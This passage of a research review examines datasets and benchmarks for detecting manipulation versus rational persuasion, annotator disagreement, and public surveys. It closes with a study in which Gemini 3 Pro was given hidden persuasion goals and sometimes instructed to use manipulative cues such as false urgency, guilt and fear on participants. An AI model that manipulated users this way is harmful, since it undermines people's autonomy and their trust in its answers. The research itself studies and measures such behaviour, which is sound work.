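Kong and colleagues tested three models, giving them either the definitions alone (zero-shot) or the definitions with a few labelled examples (few-shot). Precision, recall and F1 are for the manipulation label. The first two rows show the scores a program would get by always returning the same answer, calculated from the number of comments with each label.

| Model | Prompt | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
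|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "rational persuasion" | | 0.62 | None flagged | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Always "manipulation" | | 0.38 | 0.38 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4.1 | Zero-shot | 0.731 | 0.615 | 0.795 | 0.693 |
| GPT-4.1 | Few-shot | 0.749 | 0.657 | 0.722 | 0.688 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Zero-shot | 0.661 | 0.534 | 0.899 | 0.670 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Few-shot | 0.730 | 0.667 | 0.588 | 0.625 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Zero-shot | 0.582 | 0.472 | 0.890 | 0.617 |
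| Llama 3.2 3B | Few-shot | 0.698 | 0.580 | 0.768 | 0.661 |

GPT-4.1's zero-shot accuracy was 0.73, which is 11 percentage points better than always answering "rational persuasion", or about 215 more correct labels out of 1,887. Llama's was lower than that baseline. Asking the models to think step by step made little difference, and GPT-4.1 did slightly worse. All three models are now small or old, but even a perfect copy of one annotator would probably have agreed with the other on only 85% to 89% of the comments.

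The models were less accurate at naming the manipulative techniques. Kong and colleagues left out authority and status quo bias, which were too rare to test, and had the models choose among the other four. Claude did best, with an accuracy of 0.666, but always choosing "negative emotional appeal" would score 0.661, because 418 of the 632 comments with one of these four labels are negative emotional appeals. Claude did better than this baseline on the rarer techniques, with a macro-averaged F1 of 0.49 against 0.20. For the rational techniques, Claude's accuracy was 0.782, compared with 0.666 for always choosing "logical appeal".

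### What happens when manipulation is rare

Manipulative comments make up 38% of SafePersuasion because the team searched for them. They would be rarer on a real forum, which matters a lot for a program that flags comments.

GPT-4.1's zero-shot recall and precision imply that it wrongly flagged about 31% of the rational persuasion comments as manipulative. With a recall of 0.795, it found about 574 of the 722 manipulative comments. Its precision was 0.615, so these 574 were 61.5% of everything it flagged, or about 933 comments. The other 359 or so came from the 1,165 rational comments.

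Suppose that 2% of the comments on a forum are manipulative and GPT-4.1 makes errors at the same rates. Of 1,000 comments, 20 are manipulative, and it flags 16 of them. It also flags about 302 of the 980 others. A moderator would have to read 318 flagged comments to find 16 manipulative ones, so only 5% of the flags would be right. In general,

precision = bR / (bR + (1 − b)f)

where b is the base rate, R the recall and f the share of harmless comments that the model flags. With R at 0.795 and f at 0.31, the results are:

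| Share of comments that are manipulative | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|
| 38% (the dataset) | 61% |
| 5% | 12% |
| 2% | 5% |
| 1% | 3% |

The 2% is an assumption, but the dataset's construction gives a rough idea of the real figure. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini flagged 7.6% of the 18,160 comments as manipulation. The annotators labelled only 722 comments as manipulation, so they confirmed at most two-thirds of the 1,100 flagged comments they checked. That would put the rate at about 5% or less, not counting any manipulation the models missed.

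The same numbers suggest that the false-alarm rate of 31% is too high an estimate for ordinary comments. At least 378 of the 1,100 suspected comments were not manipulation. Even if the annotators discarded as many of these as possible, at least 265 stayed in the dataset as rational persuasion. Two related models had therefore already mistaken nearly a quarter of the rational comments for manipulation, and GPT-4.1 may well have made the same mistakes.

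A lower false-alarm rate would help, but even if GPT-4.1 flagged only 10% of rational comments, just 14% of its flags would be right at a base rate of 2%. For half of them to be right, it would have to flag no more than 1.6% of rational comments while still finding 79.5% of the manipulative ones. This recall estimate is probably too high, because the search left out most of the manipulation that the earlier models overlooked.

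Wang, Yang and colleagues (*MentalManip*, 2024) had the same problem with film dialogues. They used GPT-4 to search a large collection of scripts and checked 1,378 of the dialogues it had flagged. Only 464 were manipulative, a precision of 0.34. On their finished dataset, where more than two-thirds of the dialogues are manipulative, GPT-4 Turbo had a precision of 0.79.

### Asking whether a dialogue is manipulative

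In MentalManip, annotators first decide whether a dialogue contains "mental manipulation", and choose from a list of techniques only if it does. Wang and colleagues define mental manipulation as using language to influence, alter or control someone's psychological state or perception for the manipulator's benefit.

The definition doesn't require the influence to be hidden or to interfere with reason. Taken literally, it covers a job applicant who truthfully describes her experience, since she wants to change the employer's perception for her own benefit. It excludes a doctor who misleads a depressed patient purely for the patient's good. Annotators presumably didn't apply it this literally and relied partly on their ordinary sense of "manipulation".

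The list of 11 techniques includes denial, evasion, playing the victim, shaming, intimidation and accusation. It also includes "persuasion or seduction", in which the manipulator uses charm, emotional appeal or logical reasoning to get someone to lower their defences. Annotators can therefore label a good argument as a manipulative technique if they already consider the dialogue manipulative. Gorin's would-be liar uses good arguments in this way, giving sound advice to win someone's trust.

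The dialogues come from film scripts. The team looked for ones likely to contain manipulation by searching for 175 phrases that websites attribute to manipulative people, such as "you are too sensitive", and by using a small classifier trained on the 1,378 dialogues they had already checked. Three students from a group of 17 then judged each dialogue. Their agreement on whether a dialogue was manipulative was 0.596 (Fleiss' kappa). The finished dataset has 4,000 dialogues, and in 2,818 of them at least two of the three students saw manipulation.

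The students often disagreed about how the manipulation worked. In 664 of the 2,818 manipulative dialogues (24%), no two students chose the same technique. They could also mark which weakness the manipulator was targeting, such as naivety, dependency or low self-esteem, but two of them agreed on a weakness in only 26% of the manipulative dialogues. People can evidently agree that someone seems manipulative without agreeing on why. A scheme with fixed sides can only put such cases in its "other" category.

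Some students also reported that long sessions made them see manipulation everywhere. Others found dialogues in which two characters manipulated each other, which made it hard to say who the victim was.

GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy was 0.66 when a prompt with no definitions asked whether the dialogue contained mental manipulation, and 0.72 when the prompt included three examples. These figures are for dialogues on which all three students agreed, where always answering "yes" would score about 0.69. The models tended to mistake swearing and nastiness for manipulation. GPT-4 Turbo flagged 312 of the 899 dialogues that all three students considered harmless, and Llama 2 13B flagged 879. After training on MentalManip, Llama's accuracy was 0.77.

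### Web videos, reality television and courtrooms

Film characters speak more dramatically than most people, so later teams looked for more natural speech. In *Boosting Large Language Models for Mental Manipulation Detection*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) built ReaMent, a set of 5,000 dialogues from unscripted web videos. They used the same definition as Wang and colleagues and accepted only annotators who matched at least 85% of MentalManip's labels in a test of 100 dialogues. Although these annotators could reproduce the earlier labels for film scenes, they agreed only moderately about everyday conversation, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52.

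Khanna, Seth and colleagues (2025), in *SELF-PERCEPT*, studied conversations among several people. Their dataset, MultiManip, has 220 dialogues from the reality show *Survivor*, whose contestants compete to avoid being voted out. Half of the dialogues are manipulative, and the dataset's 11 manipulation techniques follow MentalManip's. Five students labelled the dialogues, with agreement of 0.429 (Fleiss' kappa). The students found anger, shaming and persuasion fairly easy to recognise, but had trouble with denial, accusation and feigned innocence. Denial and feigned innocence are hard to tell from honesty without knowing what the person did.

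In the team's method, a language model first lists what each person says and does, including any mismatch between words and behaviour, and then infers their attitudes and names the techniques. With this method, GPT-4o had a precision of 0.31 and a recall of 0.20. With the other prompts, its precision was about 0.20 and its recall at most 0.32. The paper also reports an F1 of 0.37 for the team's method, but F1 can't be higher than both precision and recall if all three are calculated in the same way, so the reported improvement is hard to interpret.

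Courtrooms are a harder test of the boundary between persuasion and manipulation, because both sides are openly trying to win. *CLAIM* (Sheshanarayana, Magar and colleagues, 2025) introduces LegalCon, a dataset of 1,063 courtroom conversations, some from the US Supreme Court and others from staged television programmes such as *Paternity Court*. The four authors labelled 663 as manipulative. They also named the main manipulator and identified the techniques used, from a list of 11 that includes gaslighting, guilt tripping and character attacks.

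The list also includes "persuasion", which the paper defines as influencing someone's beliefs or actions through reasoning or by appealing to their interests. Most of a lawyer's job fits this definition. A lawyer who presents only the facts that help a client isn't hiding the aim of helping that client from the judge, and the opposing lawyer can supply the missing facts. Much of this would not be manipulation on the hidden-influence account.

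In a sample of 100 conversations, the annotators' kappa was 0.68 for whether there was manipulation and 0.59 for who the main manipulator was. Krippendorff's alpha for the techniques was 0.41. As in MentalManip, annotators agreed more on whether manipulation was present than on which techniques were used.

CLAIM, the team's detection method, first uses a language model to summarise what the plaintiff and the defendant each want. Four copies of Mistral 7B, a small model the team trained on LegalCon, then use these summaries. One predicts whether there is manipulation, another identifies the manipulator and techniques, a third searches for supporting evidence, and the last combines the answers. The method had an accuracy of 0.73 for detecting manipulation, compared with 0.61 for Mistral without this training or any examples and 0.62 for always answering "manipulative". It identified the right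 manipulator 61% of the time.

In one of the paper's examples, a plaintiff is suing for $3,375 she says she is owed for her work. The summary of her intent is that she wants to be paid, which she has told the court herself. The method labels her the main manipulator, for emotional appeal, framing the narrative and character attack. Whether or not that label is right, the summary doesn't reveal a hidden aim, and a more accurate summary of openly stated aims wouldn't either.

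### One model, three answer keys

Gao and colleagues tested GPT-5 Chat, a 2025 model, on MentalManip, ReaMent and LegalCon. The share of harmless dialogues it flagged can be calculated from its precision, its recall and the proportion of harmless dialogues in each test set.

| Dataset | Accuracy of always answering "yes" | GPT-5 Chat's accuracy | Manipulative dialogues found | Harmless dialogues flagged |
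|---|---|---|---|---|
| MentalManip (films) | 69% | 72.6% | 96% | 80% |
| ReaMent (web videos) | 70% | 70.9% | 95% | 85% |
| LegalCon (courtrooms) | 61% | 64.9% | 46% | 5% |

GPT-5 Chat labelled almost all the film and video dialogues manipulative but flagged very little in court. Its accuracy doesn't show this difference, because it is only slightly above the baseline in all three cases. The harmless film and video dialogues are unusually difficult, since many were selected by searching for suspicious phrases, so GPT-5 Chat would probably flag fewer ordinary conversations. Even so, it raised far more false alarms on films than in court, so testing it on only one of them would have given a badly wrong estimate for the other.

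The team also trained smaller models, using a larger model to write extra dialogues and explanations. MiniCPM3-4B was 79% accurate on MentalManip, 80% on ReaMent and 91% on LegalCon. It was much more balanced than GPT-5 Chat, but it still flagged 47% of the harmless film dialogues as manipulative.

The 91% on LegalCon is surprisingly high. It corresponds to a kappa of about 0.81 with the answer key, while the human annotators had a kappa of only 0.68 with each other. One reason may be that LegalCon was meant to include only conversations on which most annotators agreed. The model may also have learned to recognise the source, since quarrels on television programmes sound very different from Supreme Court hearings. If the television conversations are more often manipulative, the model could score well without recognising manipulation.

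The film and video scores also leave out the hardest cases, because Gao and colleagues used only dialogues on which all the annotators agreed. This meant dropping a third of ReaMent. A detector on a real platform would have to deal with dialogues like the dropped ones too.

### The same technique in different schemes

The table shows how four schemes treat five common ways of influencing someone. *IMPACTeen* (Szczęsny, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues, 2026) is included for contrast because it labels 1,021 texts about teenagers with 20 techniques from the SITT taxonomy but does not assign those techniques to persuasion or manipulation.

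| Scheme | Authority | Scarcity | Guilt | Personal disclosure | Evidence or reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafePersuasion | Manipulation | Manipulation | Manipulation | Rational persuasion | Rational persuasion |
| MentalManip | No label | No label | Manipulative, usually as accusation | No label | Manipulative if it lowers someone's defences |
| LegalCon | No label | No label | Manipulative, as guilt tripping | No label | Manipulative, as persuasion |
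| IMPACTeen | Technique without a side | No label | Technique without a side | No label | No label |

In MentalManip and LegalCon, these labels apply only once an annotator has judged the whole dialogue manipulative. "No label" means the scheme has no separate category for the technique. A plaintiff's personal story in LegalCon might count as an emotional appeal or as playing the victim.

The three schemes that separate persuasion from manipulation agree only in treating guilt as manipulative, and the people in Muir and colleagues' survey also placed guilt close to manipulation. The schemes disagree most about reasoning. A logical argument is the most common sign of rational persuasion in SafePersuasion but a manipulative technique in LegalCon. Training a model on the merged datasets would teach it that reasoning is evidence both for and against manipulation.

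*Detecting Winning Arguments with Large Language Models and Persuasion Strategies* (2026) draws the boundary differently. It sorts arguments, including some from Change My View, by six persuasion strategies. One of these is "manipulative wording", meaning loaded, confusing or exaggerated language that affects the reader emotionally. A calm sentence that plays on someone's guilt would be manipulation in SafePersuasion, but might not count as manipulative wording here.

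Smith and colleagues' warning interface highlights 17 tactics taken from *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), which treats whether something is manipulation and whether it is wrong as separate questions. Calling appeals to scarcity and authority manipulative is easier to defend here than on Reddit, because the experimenters knew the chatbot's hidden aim.

Smith and colleagues could not reliably identify the tactics in 100 chatbot replies from the text alone. Two of the authors agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.35 to 0.49, and a language model agreed with them at only 0.01 to 0.11, hardly better than chance. The team dropped the classifier and had the interface take each tactic from the plan the chatbot wrote before its reply.

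The word "manipulation" may cause some of the disagreement. In *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), a study of AI systems that try to influence each other, people checked the influence techniques that an automated scorer had identified. They rejected about a third of those labelled manipulation, social engineering or commitment, but only about a fifth of those with the other five labels. Sometimes the scorer labelled it manipulation when one system merely reframed a finding. The checkers' judgments were not fully reliable either. When two checkers judged the same items, they agreed 76% of the time, but their kappa was only 0.14, because they accepted most items and would often have agreed by chance.

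## How readers and annotators draw the line

People who label texts for manipulation may disagree partly because they mean different things by the word. Muir and colleagues studied how the British public uses the word, in the survey where guilt fell slightly to the coercive side of manipulation. They also asked what the techniques people call manipulative have in common.

### Forty techniques in two clusters

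To find the techniques, the team screened 2,129 records of persuasion research and drew on 34 articles. It kept techniques that appeared in several settings, such as negotiations, family decisions and online grooming. This produced 42 techniques in seven groups: rapport, negotiating, emotion, logic, authority, social proof and pressure. Some people in a pilot study didn't understand "concede argument" and "withdraw claim", so the main survey used the other 40.

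The team recruited 182 people to rate each technique from 1 to 7 on five scales, then excluded 18 who had given everything the same score, leaving 164. One scale ran from persuasion through manipulation to coercion. The others measured how harmful the technique was in itself, how well it would work on the rater, how little choice it would leave the rater, and how covert it was (how well it hid the speaker's intentions).

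A cluster analysis then grouped similar sets of ratings by their scores for influence type, harm and covertness. It produced two clusters, which the team named "Persuasion" and "Manipulative-Coercion".

| | Persuasion | Manipulative-Coercion |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all ratings | 54% | 46% |
| Influence type (1 persuasion, 7 coercion) | 2.71 | 5.01 |
| Harm | 2.22 | 4.89 |
| Covertness | 4.12 | 2.53 |

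Eighteen techniques belonged mainly to the first cluster and 12 to the second. The other 10, including emotional pleas, promises of rewards and appeals to social norms, did not fit clearly into either. Manipulation did not form its own cluster.

Being friendly and helpful had the highest covertness score (5.06), followed by humour (4.75), and threats had the lowest (1.71). Muir and colleagues had predicted the opposite from theory, expecting manipulative and coercive techniques to be the most covert.

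People also disagreed about individual techniques. Presenting logical reasons had the most persuasive average rating of any technique, but 57 of 159 people gave it ratings that put it in the second cluster. Some of them may have thought that reasons can be manipulative, especially from someone who wants your money. Others may have found the speaker's aim obvious, since open techniques tend to fall in the second cluster.

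### Is manipulation really more open than persuasion?

The number of clusters depends partly on which ratings go into the analysis. The team left out effectiveness and choice because those ratings did little to separate the groups. When the analysis included all five ratings, three of five runs produced three clusters, although these were less distinct. The survey is therefore weak evidence that people have only two categories.

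The second cluster also combines manipulation with coercion, and few people would expect a threat to be covert. To look at the middle of the scale separately, this table uses the published averages for each technique. It groups the 40 techniques by average influence rating and gives the mean of their other scores.

| Average influence rating | Techniques | Covertness | Harm | Lack of choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
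| Below 3.5 (towards persuasion) | 17 | 3.71 | 2.71 | 3.02 |
| 3.5 to 4.5 (near manipulation) | 14 | 3.54 | 3.30 | 3.28 |
| Above 4.5 (towards coercion) | 9 | 2.60 | 5.04 | 3.89 |

The techniques nearest to manipulation are almost as covert as the persuasive ones, and only those closer to coercion are much less covert. So the survey gives good evidence that people find coercive techniques overt, but much weaker evidence that they find manipulation more overt than persuasion.

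Threats, intimidation and forcefulness explain only part of the drop in covertness from the first cluster to the second. The 18 techniques in the first cluster have a mean covertness of 3.88, and the 12 in the second have a mean of 2.66. Leaving out those three techniques raises the second cluster's mean to 2.92, which closes about a fifth of the gap. The remaining nine include anger, victim blaming and peer pressure, which are also easy to notice.

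The persuasive techniques also vary in covertness. The four rapport techniques, such as flattery and personal disclosure, average 4.53, while the five appeals to logic average 3.32. By "covert persuasion", the team mostly means building rapport and telling stories rather than making arguments.

The influence scale may have shaped the answers. Someone who sees flattery as dishonest but free of pressure has no score that fits this view well. A score of 4 means "manipulation" but is also halfway to coercion, and a lower score places flattery closer to honest persuasion.

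The scenario also told participants little about the speaker or the relationship. They gave friendliness an average influence rating of 2.96, which is on the persuasion side of manipulation. But when the team tested its list on real transcripts, rapport was especially common in an online grooming conversation, where friendliness can be part of serious abuse. Context can also make a technique seem less manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that making someone feel guilty may not be manipulation if they were about to do something seriously immoral.

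The hardest problem to fix is that people can't rate an influence they wouldn't notice. The survey described every technique to participants and told them the speaker wanted something from them. It also left out lying, gaslighting and wording like that of the doctor who says 10% of patients do not survive. A survey could describe the doctor's trick, but participants would then know about it, unlike the patient.

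### Which accounts the ratings trouble

The ratings fit least well with the view that manipulators hide their intentions. Participants thought that friendliness and humour hid a speaker's intentions better than anything else listed, yet placed both on the persuasion side of manipulation. A defender of the view could reply that participants were picturing ordinary friendliness. They might have called it manipulation if the survey had described a stranger who befriends you to get your savings.

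The survey is weaker evidence against Susser and colleagues' account, because it asked only about intentions and their account concerns awareness of the influence itself. You may know exactly what a salesperson wants and still not notice how a compliment affects you.

The survey gives little independent support to the idea that manipulation lies on a scale of pressure between persuasion and coercion, because it used that scale to collect the ratings. Lack of choice rises only slightly along the scale. Even threats scored only 4.31 out of 7, so many people thought they could still refuse. Muir and colleagues note that people often underestimate how easily others can influence them.

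Harm separates the groups better than choice or covertness. This suggests that people use "manipulative" partly to condemn a technique, which fits the common view that manipulation is objectionable. But it doesn't show what makes manipulation objectionable, because it doesn't show whether people think guilt trips are manipulative because they are harmful or the other way around.

Noggle's and Klenk's accounts have hardly been tested. For Noggle, manipulation depends on whether the influencer believes they are leading someone astray, and for Klenk, on whether they care about showing the person reasons. To test either account, a study would have to keep the words the same and change what participants know about the speaker. One group could read that the friend in the pub example honestly believes you owe them a visit, and another that the friend only wants someone to pay for the drinks.

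### When people supply their own examples

Some researchers ask people for examples of manipulation instead of giving them a list. Medical Xpress (2023) describes a 2018 study that did this in Australia, Canada, the UK and the US. About 45% of the examples of psychological manipulation came from marketing and advertising, especially subliminal advertising. Research, such as the use of placebos, accounted for 19%, and political campaigns for 7%. People typically described methods that subtly changed someone's mood or thoughts, such as piping the smell of fresh bread out of a shop. Answers were similar across countries, ages and political views.

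These examples are much closer to hidden influence than the guilt and peer pressure in the British survey, but this kind of research often asks specifically about influence outside awareness. *Folk beliefs about where manipulation outside of awareness occurs*, for instance, asked 961 people in 27 countries for an experience in which they suspected "unconscious manipulation". Someone who answers with a subliminal advertisement may still think an open guilt trip is manipulation. The British survey described every technique and these studies asked for hidden ones, so neither can show whether people think manipulation has to be hidden.

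The psychologist Magda Osman studied whether people think hidden influence takes away their freedom. In experiments with 198 and 100 people, she presented examples that other people had supplied. Participants rated how far each influence worked through the unconscious, how free the behaviour was, and how much conscious control the person had. They rated conscious control higher than unconscious influence for politics, but lower for therapy. So people don't treat hidden influence and free choice as simple opposites. They may believe that a campaign works on voters without their noticing and still hold the voters responsible for how they vote. The first of three studies in *Public perceptions of manipulations on behavior outside of awareness*, with 222 people, replicated earlier findings.

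In a master's thesis on climate-friendly behaviour, Dekker (2024) notes that psychological insights can make public messages more effective but may also make them seem more manipulative. Dekker's personal lesson is that anyone who wants people to do something should at least give them reasons.

In *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025), Klenk wrote that only the studies by Osman and Bechlivanidis explicitly addressed the ordinary concept of manipulation. He wants to know whether politics or personality affects where people draw the line, and whether they have ideas about manipulation that no current theory covers. He also points out that an AI system could change its users' views on what counts as manipulation. If a chatbot convinced people that guilt trips were fine, fewer of its users would object to them in a survey.

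Even a perfect survey would only show how people use the word. If most people thought that the doctor's "10% do not survive" was honest persuasion, a philosopher could still argue that they had missed something important. How people use the word matters more for an annotation project, because its labels usually come from ordinary readers or people trained to agree with them.

### Annotators become surer without agreeing more

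Practice might bring people's judgements closer together. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2026) followed 25 people as they labelled 1,021 AI-written dialogues about influence on teenagers. The dialogues appear to be the IMPACTeen collection. The annotators were psychologists, communication experts, teachers, parents and adolescents, with five people in each group, and one person from each group labelled each dialogue.

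All the annotators attended a training session on social influence and the definitions. They each labelled 30 dialogues, attended a session to clear up questions, and labelled about 174 more. They then labelled the first 30 again from scratch.

| Measure | First time | Second time |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes per dialogue | 6.56 | 5.86 |
| Certainty, out of 5 | 3.67 | 3.92 |
| Technique labels in total | 1,821 | 1,816 |
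| Agreement, everyone (Krippendorff's alpha) | 0.319 | 0.327 |
| Agreement, psychologists and communication experts | 0.383 | 0.405 |
| Agreement, teachers, parents and adolescents | 0.290 | 0.286 |

The annotators became faster and more certain, but the small rise in their overall agreement was not statistically significant. Agreement among the experts was higher than among the others from the start and rose slightly. The annotators may have become faster partly because they remembered the dialogues.

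The total stayed stable, but many individual labels changed. On average, annotators kept only 65% of their earlier labels for a technique. They kept 75% for door-in-the-face (making a large request so that a smaller one seems modest), but only 41% for "liking". They often replaced "liking" with "labelling" (telling people what kind of person they are). Markiewicz and colleagues reasonably suggest that annotators were moving from a vague impression to a more specific technique.

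Other changes are harder to judge because there was no independent answer key. In interviews, annotators described reading irony as manipulation and looking for hidden intent in remarks that had once seemed neutral. They may have learned to notice subtle influence or become too suspicious, like the MentalManip annotators who began to see manipulation everywhere.

The team also tested whether the later labels were better for models. It gave DeepSeek-V3.2 some labelled dialogues as examples and compared its answers with the labels most annotators had chosen for the large middle set. The score was Jaccard similarity, which is the number of labels two lists share divided by the number of distinct labels across the two. If the annotators chose guilt and flattery and the model chose guilt and scarcity, the score would be one-third.

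With no examples, DeepSeek scored 0.383. With 30 examples, it scored 0.521 using the early labels and 0.536 using the later ones. Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller model that the team trained on the labels, improved from 0.268 to 0.275. When the team accepted any technique chosen by at least two of the five annotators, instead of three, both models did much worse and the difference between early and later labels was insignificant.

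The gain doesn't necessarily mean that the later labels were more accurate. The same annotators labelled the test dialogues after their first attempt at the 30. If they had settled into habits by then, their later labels would match the test labels better even if the habits were bad.

### Why two annotators disagree

Suppose five annotators read "A real friend would come", and three call it manipulation while two do not. A majority vote would label the sentence manipulation without showing why the annotators disagreed.

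One annotator may have made a mistake, perhaps because of tiredness. The annotators in *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (Pastor and Oostdijk, 2026) said that their work got noticeably worse after two hours a day. They were looking for enthymemes, arguments that leave a premise or conclusion unstated. The friend's message is one because it leaves out the premise that anyone who stays at home is not a real friend.

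Asking people to label the same text twice helps reveal mistakes. In the study of teenage dialogues, people agreed with their own earlier labels at an alpha of 0.442, only moderately better than they agreed with each other. Much of the disagreement therefore can't come from fixed differences between people, although some of the changed labels probably reflect learning rather than error.

The annotators may also lack context and assume different things about the situation. One may imagine a friend who knows that you have no money, and another a friend who is joking. They might agree if the researchers showed them the rest of the conversation.

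Unclear instructions can cause similar disagreements. For *Inter-Agent Influence*, 247 people checked an automated scorer's labels in 300 conversations between AI systems and rejected about a third of its manipulation labels. The team then read 48 disagreements over several labels to find out why people disagreed with the scorer. They favoured cases where two people had rejected its answer.

Of the 48 disagreements the team read, 12 were plain mistakes by the scorer. For example, it sometimes recorded that an AI system had refused its instructions when the system had only turned down a request from the other side. Almost all of the other 36 came from unclear instructions. The team defined manipulation as exploiting mental shortcuts and biases to undermine the other side's ability to decide for itself, but gave examples that were somewhat broader. The scorer tended to follow the examples,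 while people tended to follow the definition. Because the team chose which disagreements to read, these numbers don't show how common each cause is overall.

The people who checked the transcripts also found threats easier to recognise than persuasion. Two people who read the same transcript agreed 77% of the time on whether one system had threatened the other (kappa 0.39), but only 58% of the time on whether it had gone beyond neutral presentation to persuade (kappa 0.17). This fits the British survey, in which threats had the highest influence rating and one of the smallest spreads.

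Finally, annotators may understand a text the same way but have different concepts of manipulation. One may think a guilt trip can't be manipulation if everyone can see it, while another thinks pressure is enough. Better instructions can get them to apply the same definition, but this doesn't show that either was wrong. For instance, the kappa of about 0.7 between the two SafePersuasion annotators may partly reflect a concept they had come to share.

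Stable differences between people should show up across many texts. Pastor and Oostdijk had 1,482 political tweets annotated in batches under the same guidelines, and agreement ranged from an alpha of 0.22 to 0.75 between batches. The batches with the highest agreement all had the same three annotators, and those with the lowest had a different three. Some annotators may have shared a way of reading, or some may have been better at the task.

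People sometimes disagree only about degree. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, two trained annotators rated how manipulative conversations were from 1 to 5 and gave the same score to only 6 of 17. The paper still reports moderate agreement, because a 3 and a 4 are much closer than a 1 and a 5. If a scheme allowed only "yes" or "no", two people with slightly different thresholds could appear to disagree completely.

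### What keeping every label can do

Many datasets publish only the majority label. Keeping all the labels preserves more information, but how much this helps depends on why people disagreed.

| Cause | How to check | What keeping all labels adds |
|---|---|---|
| Error | Ask the same people again later | Shows which annotators are often inconsistent |
| Missing context | Supply the facts and ask again | Marks texts that may need more context |
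| Unclear instructions | Reword them and ask again | Shows which labels cause trouble |
| Different concepts | Ask for reasons and compare each person's labels across texts | Preserves each concept, if every label stays linked to its annotator |

When annotators disagree because some of them made mistakes, a majority vote works well. If each of five annotators is right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right about 94% of the time. The individual labels can improve on this by showing whose votes should count for less.

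A majority vote among annotators can't supply facts that none of them have. Five annotators who can't see the booking records may all accept "Only two places are left", and they will all be wrong if there are twelve. Keeping their individual labels doesn't help in this case, because all five are the same.

When annotators have different concepts of manipulation, the majority label depends on who is on the panel. Suppose 60% of the public count an open guilt trip as manipulation. A random panel of five will label it manipulation by majority vote about 68% of the time. In the other 32% of cases, the answer key will contain the opposite label, even though no annotator has made a mistake.

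A model can learn from disagreement between annotators. Pastor and Oostdijk trained one model on majority labels and another on probabilities estimated from all the annotators' labels. On the test tweets, the second model had higher recall for arguments with an unstated part (0.71 against 0.61) and higher F1 (0.61 against 0.56). The test set had only 51 such tweets, of which the second model found about 36 and the first about 31. The two models also used different training objectives, so the disagreement may not have caused the whole improvement.

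The method used to estimate the probabilities is better suited to annotators who make errors than to annotators who understand manipulation differently. It assumes that every tweet has one true label and estimates how reliably each annotator identifies it. If two of five annotators consistently denied that open guilt trips were manipulation, the method could treat those two as unreliable. A model that predicted each annotator's label separately would preserve their view. A tool for teenagers could then give more weight to what adolescents find manipulative, although the five adolescents in the dialogue study are too few to represent teenagers in general.

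Even a complete set of labels doesn't record people's reasons for choosing them. Pastor and Oostdijk asked their annotators to write out the missing premise, and found that people sometimes chose the same label for different reasons. Three people could likewise call "A real friend would come" manipulation, one because they think the speaker is lying, another because they object to the pressure, and the third because they think the speaker doesn't care whether the listener can afford it.

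## Where the line is drawn in AI evaluations and law

A company deciding whether a chatbot is fit for release has to resolve disagreements between annotators that researchers can leave open, and so does a regulator deciding whether to fine the company. AI developers mostly look at how a system influences people, while under European law it also matters how much damage the influence does.

### Harm from the process and harm from the outcome

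El-Sayed and colleagues divide persuasion in the broad sense into rational persuasion and manipulation, either of which can do harm. Outcome harm comes from what a person ends up believing or doing. Rational persuasion can cause it, as when someone gives you excellent reasons to cook a child a nutritious meal and neither of you knows that the child is allergic to one of the ingredients. Process harm comes from the way a person is influenced, and in this framework only manipulation causes it, by damaging the person's autonomy or the soundness of their thinking. Arguments in technical language that the listener can't follow count as manipulation disguised as reasoning, because rational persuasion has to suit its audience.

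El-Sayed and colleagues focus on process harm, partly because outcomes are hard to predict. A chatbot that persuades people to count calories may help one user and endanger another who is already underweight. The developer can't foresee every such case but can check whether the chatbot exaggerates. They also point to a broad consensus that manipulation is harmful, but people who agree on that can still disagree about which influences are manipulation.

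This definition of manipulation requires neither intention nor secrecy, so it suits AI systems whose intentions are in doubt. But someone still has to judge which influences are likely to damage a person's decision-making.

The paper lists six mechanisms through which AI systems persuade:

- trust and rapport, for example through flattery or constant agreement
- anthropomorphism, meaning that the system seems human, for example by appearing to have feelings
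- personalisation, such as adapting to a user's views or personality
- deception and lack of transparency, such as false claims of expertise
- manipulative strategies, such as gaslighting, scapegoating and pressure to conform
- changes to how choices appear, such as defaults, decoy options and cherry-picked facts

Not all of these are manipulative in themselves. El-Sayed and colleagues see little process harm in personalisation, since a good adviser who suggested a break to someone with a history of burnout would also fit the reasons to that person's situation. But the same knowledge would help a system frighten an anxious person. They admit that the line between rational persuasion and manipulation is "hard to sustain in practice", because one conversation often contains both.

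### Google DeepMind's experiment

In March 2026, a Google DeepMind team that included two of the same researchers applied the framework. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* describes nine studies of the model Gemini 3 Pro in public policy, finance and health, with 10,101 participants in total (3,749 in the United States, 3,590 in the UK and 2,762 in India).

Participants first gave their view on a scale from 0 to 100. In the policy studies, the question might be whether the police should use live facial recognition. In finance, people divided an imaginary sum between a stable fund and a risky one, and in health they chose between two food supplements. They then learned more about the subject in one of three ways:

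- **Explicit steering:** they talked to a model that had a hidden goal, such as winning support for the policy, and instructions to use specific manipulative cues.
- **Non-explicit steering:** the model had the same kind of hidden goal but no instruction to use the cues, and the researchers told it not to deceive people or invent misinformation.
- **Control:** they read cards with arguments that favoured one side, and had no contact with the model.

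Each chat lasted at least five exchanges. Afterwards, participants gave their view again and could act on it, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus payment. The charities, funds and supplements were fictitious.

The team looked for eight cues, which it chose with help from outside experts. The last column below shows how each definition applies to fair remarks.

| Cue | What the model does | Could a fair remark fit? |
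|---|---|---|
| False promises | Offers a reward that it can't ensure and that is very unlikely to come | No |
| False urgency or scarcity | Presses for a decision by stressing limited time or supply | Yes, if the deadline is real |
| Appeal to guilt | Makes someone feel that they have acted badly, or would by doing nothing | Yes, if they have |
| Appeal to fear | Stirs up excessive emotion by exaggerating or inventing dangers | No |
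| Doubt in environment | Raises questions about information from other people, institutions or the news | Yes, if the information is wrong |
| Doubt in perception | Questions someone's viewpoint, abilities or memory | Yes, if they have misremembered |
| Othering and maligning | Gives an out-group bad traits or blames it unfairly | Rarely |
| Social conformity pressure | Presses someone to follow a group's norms | Yes, if the norm is a good one |

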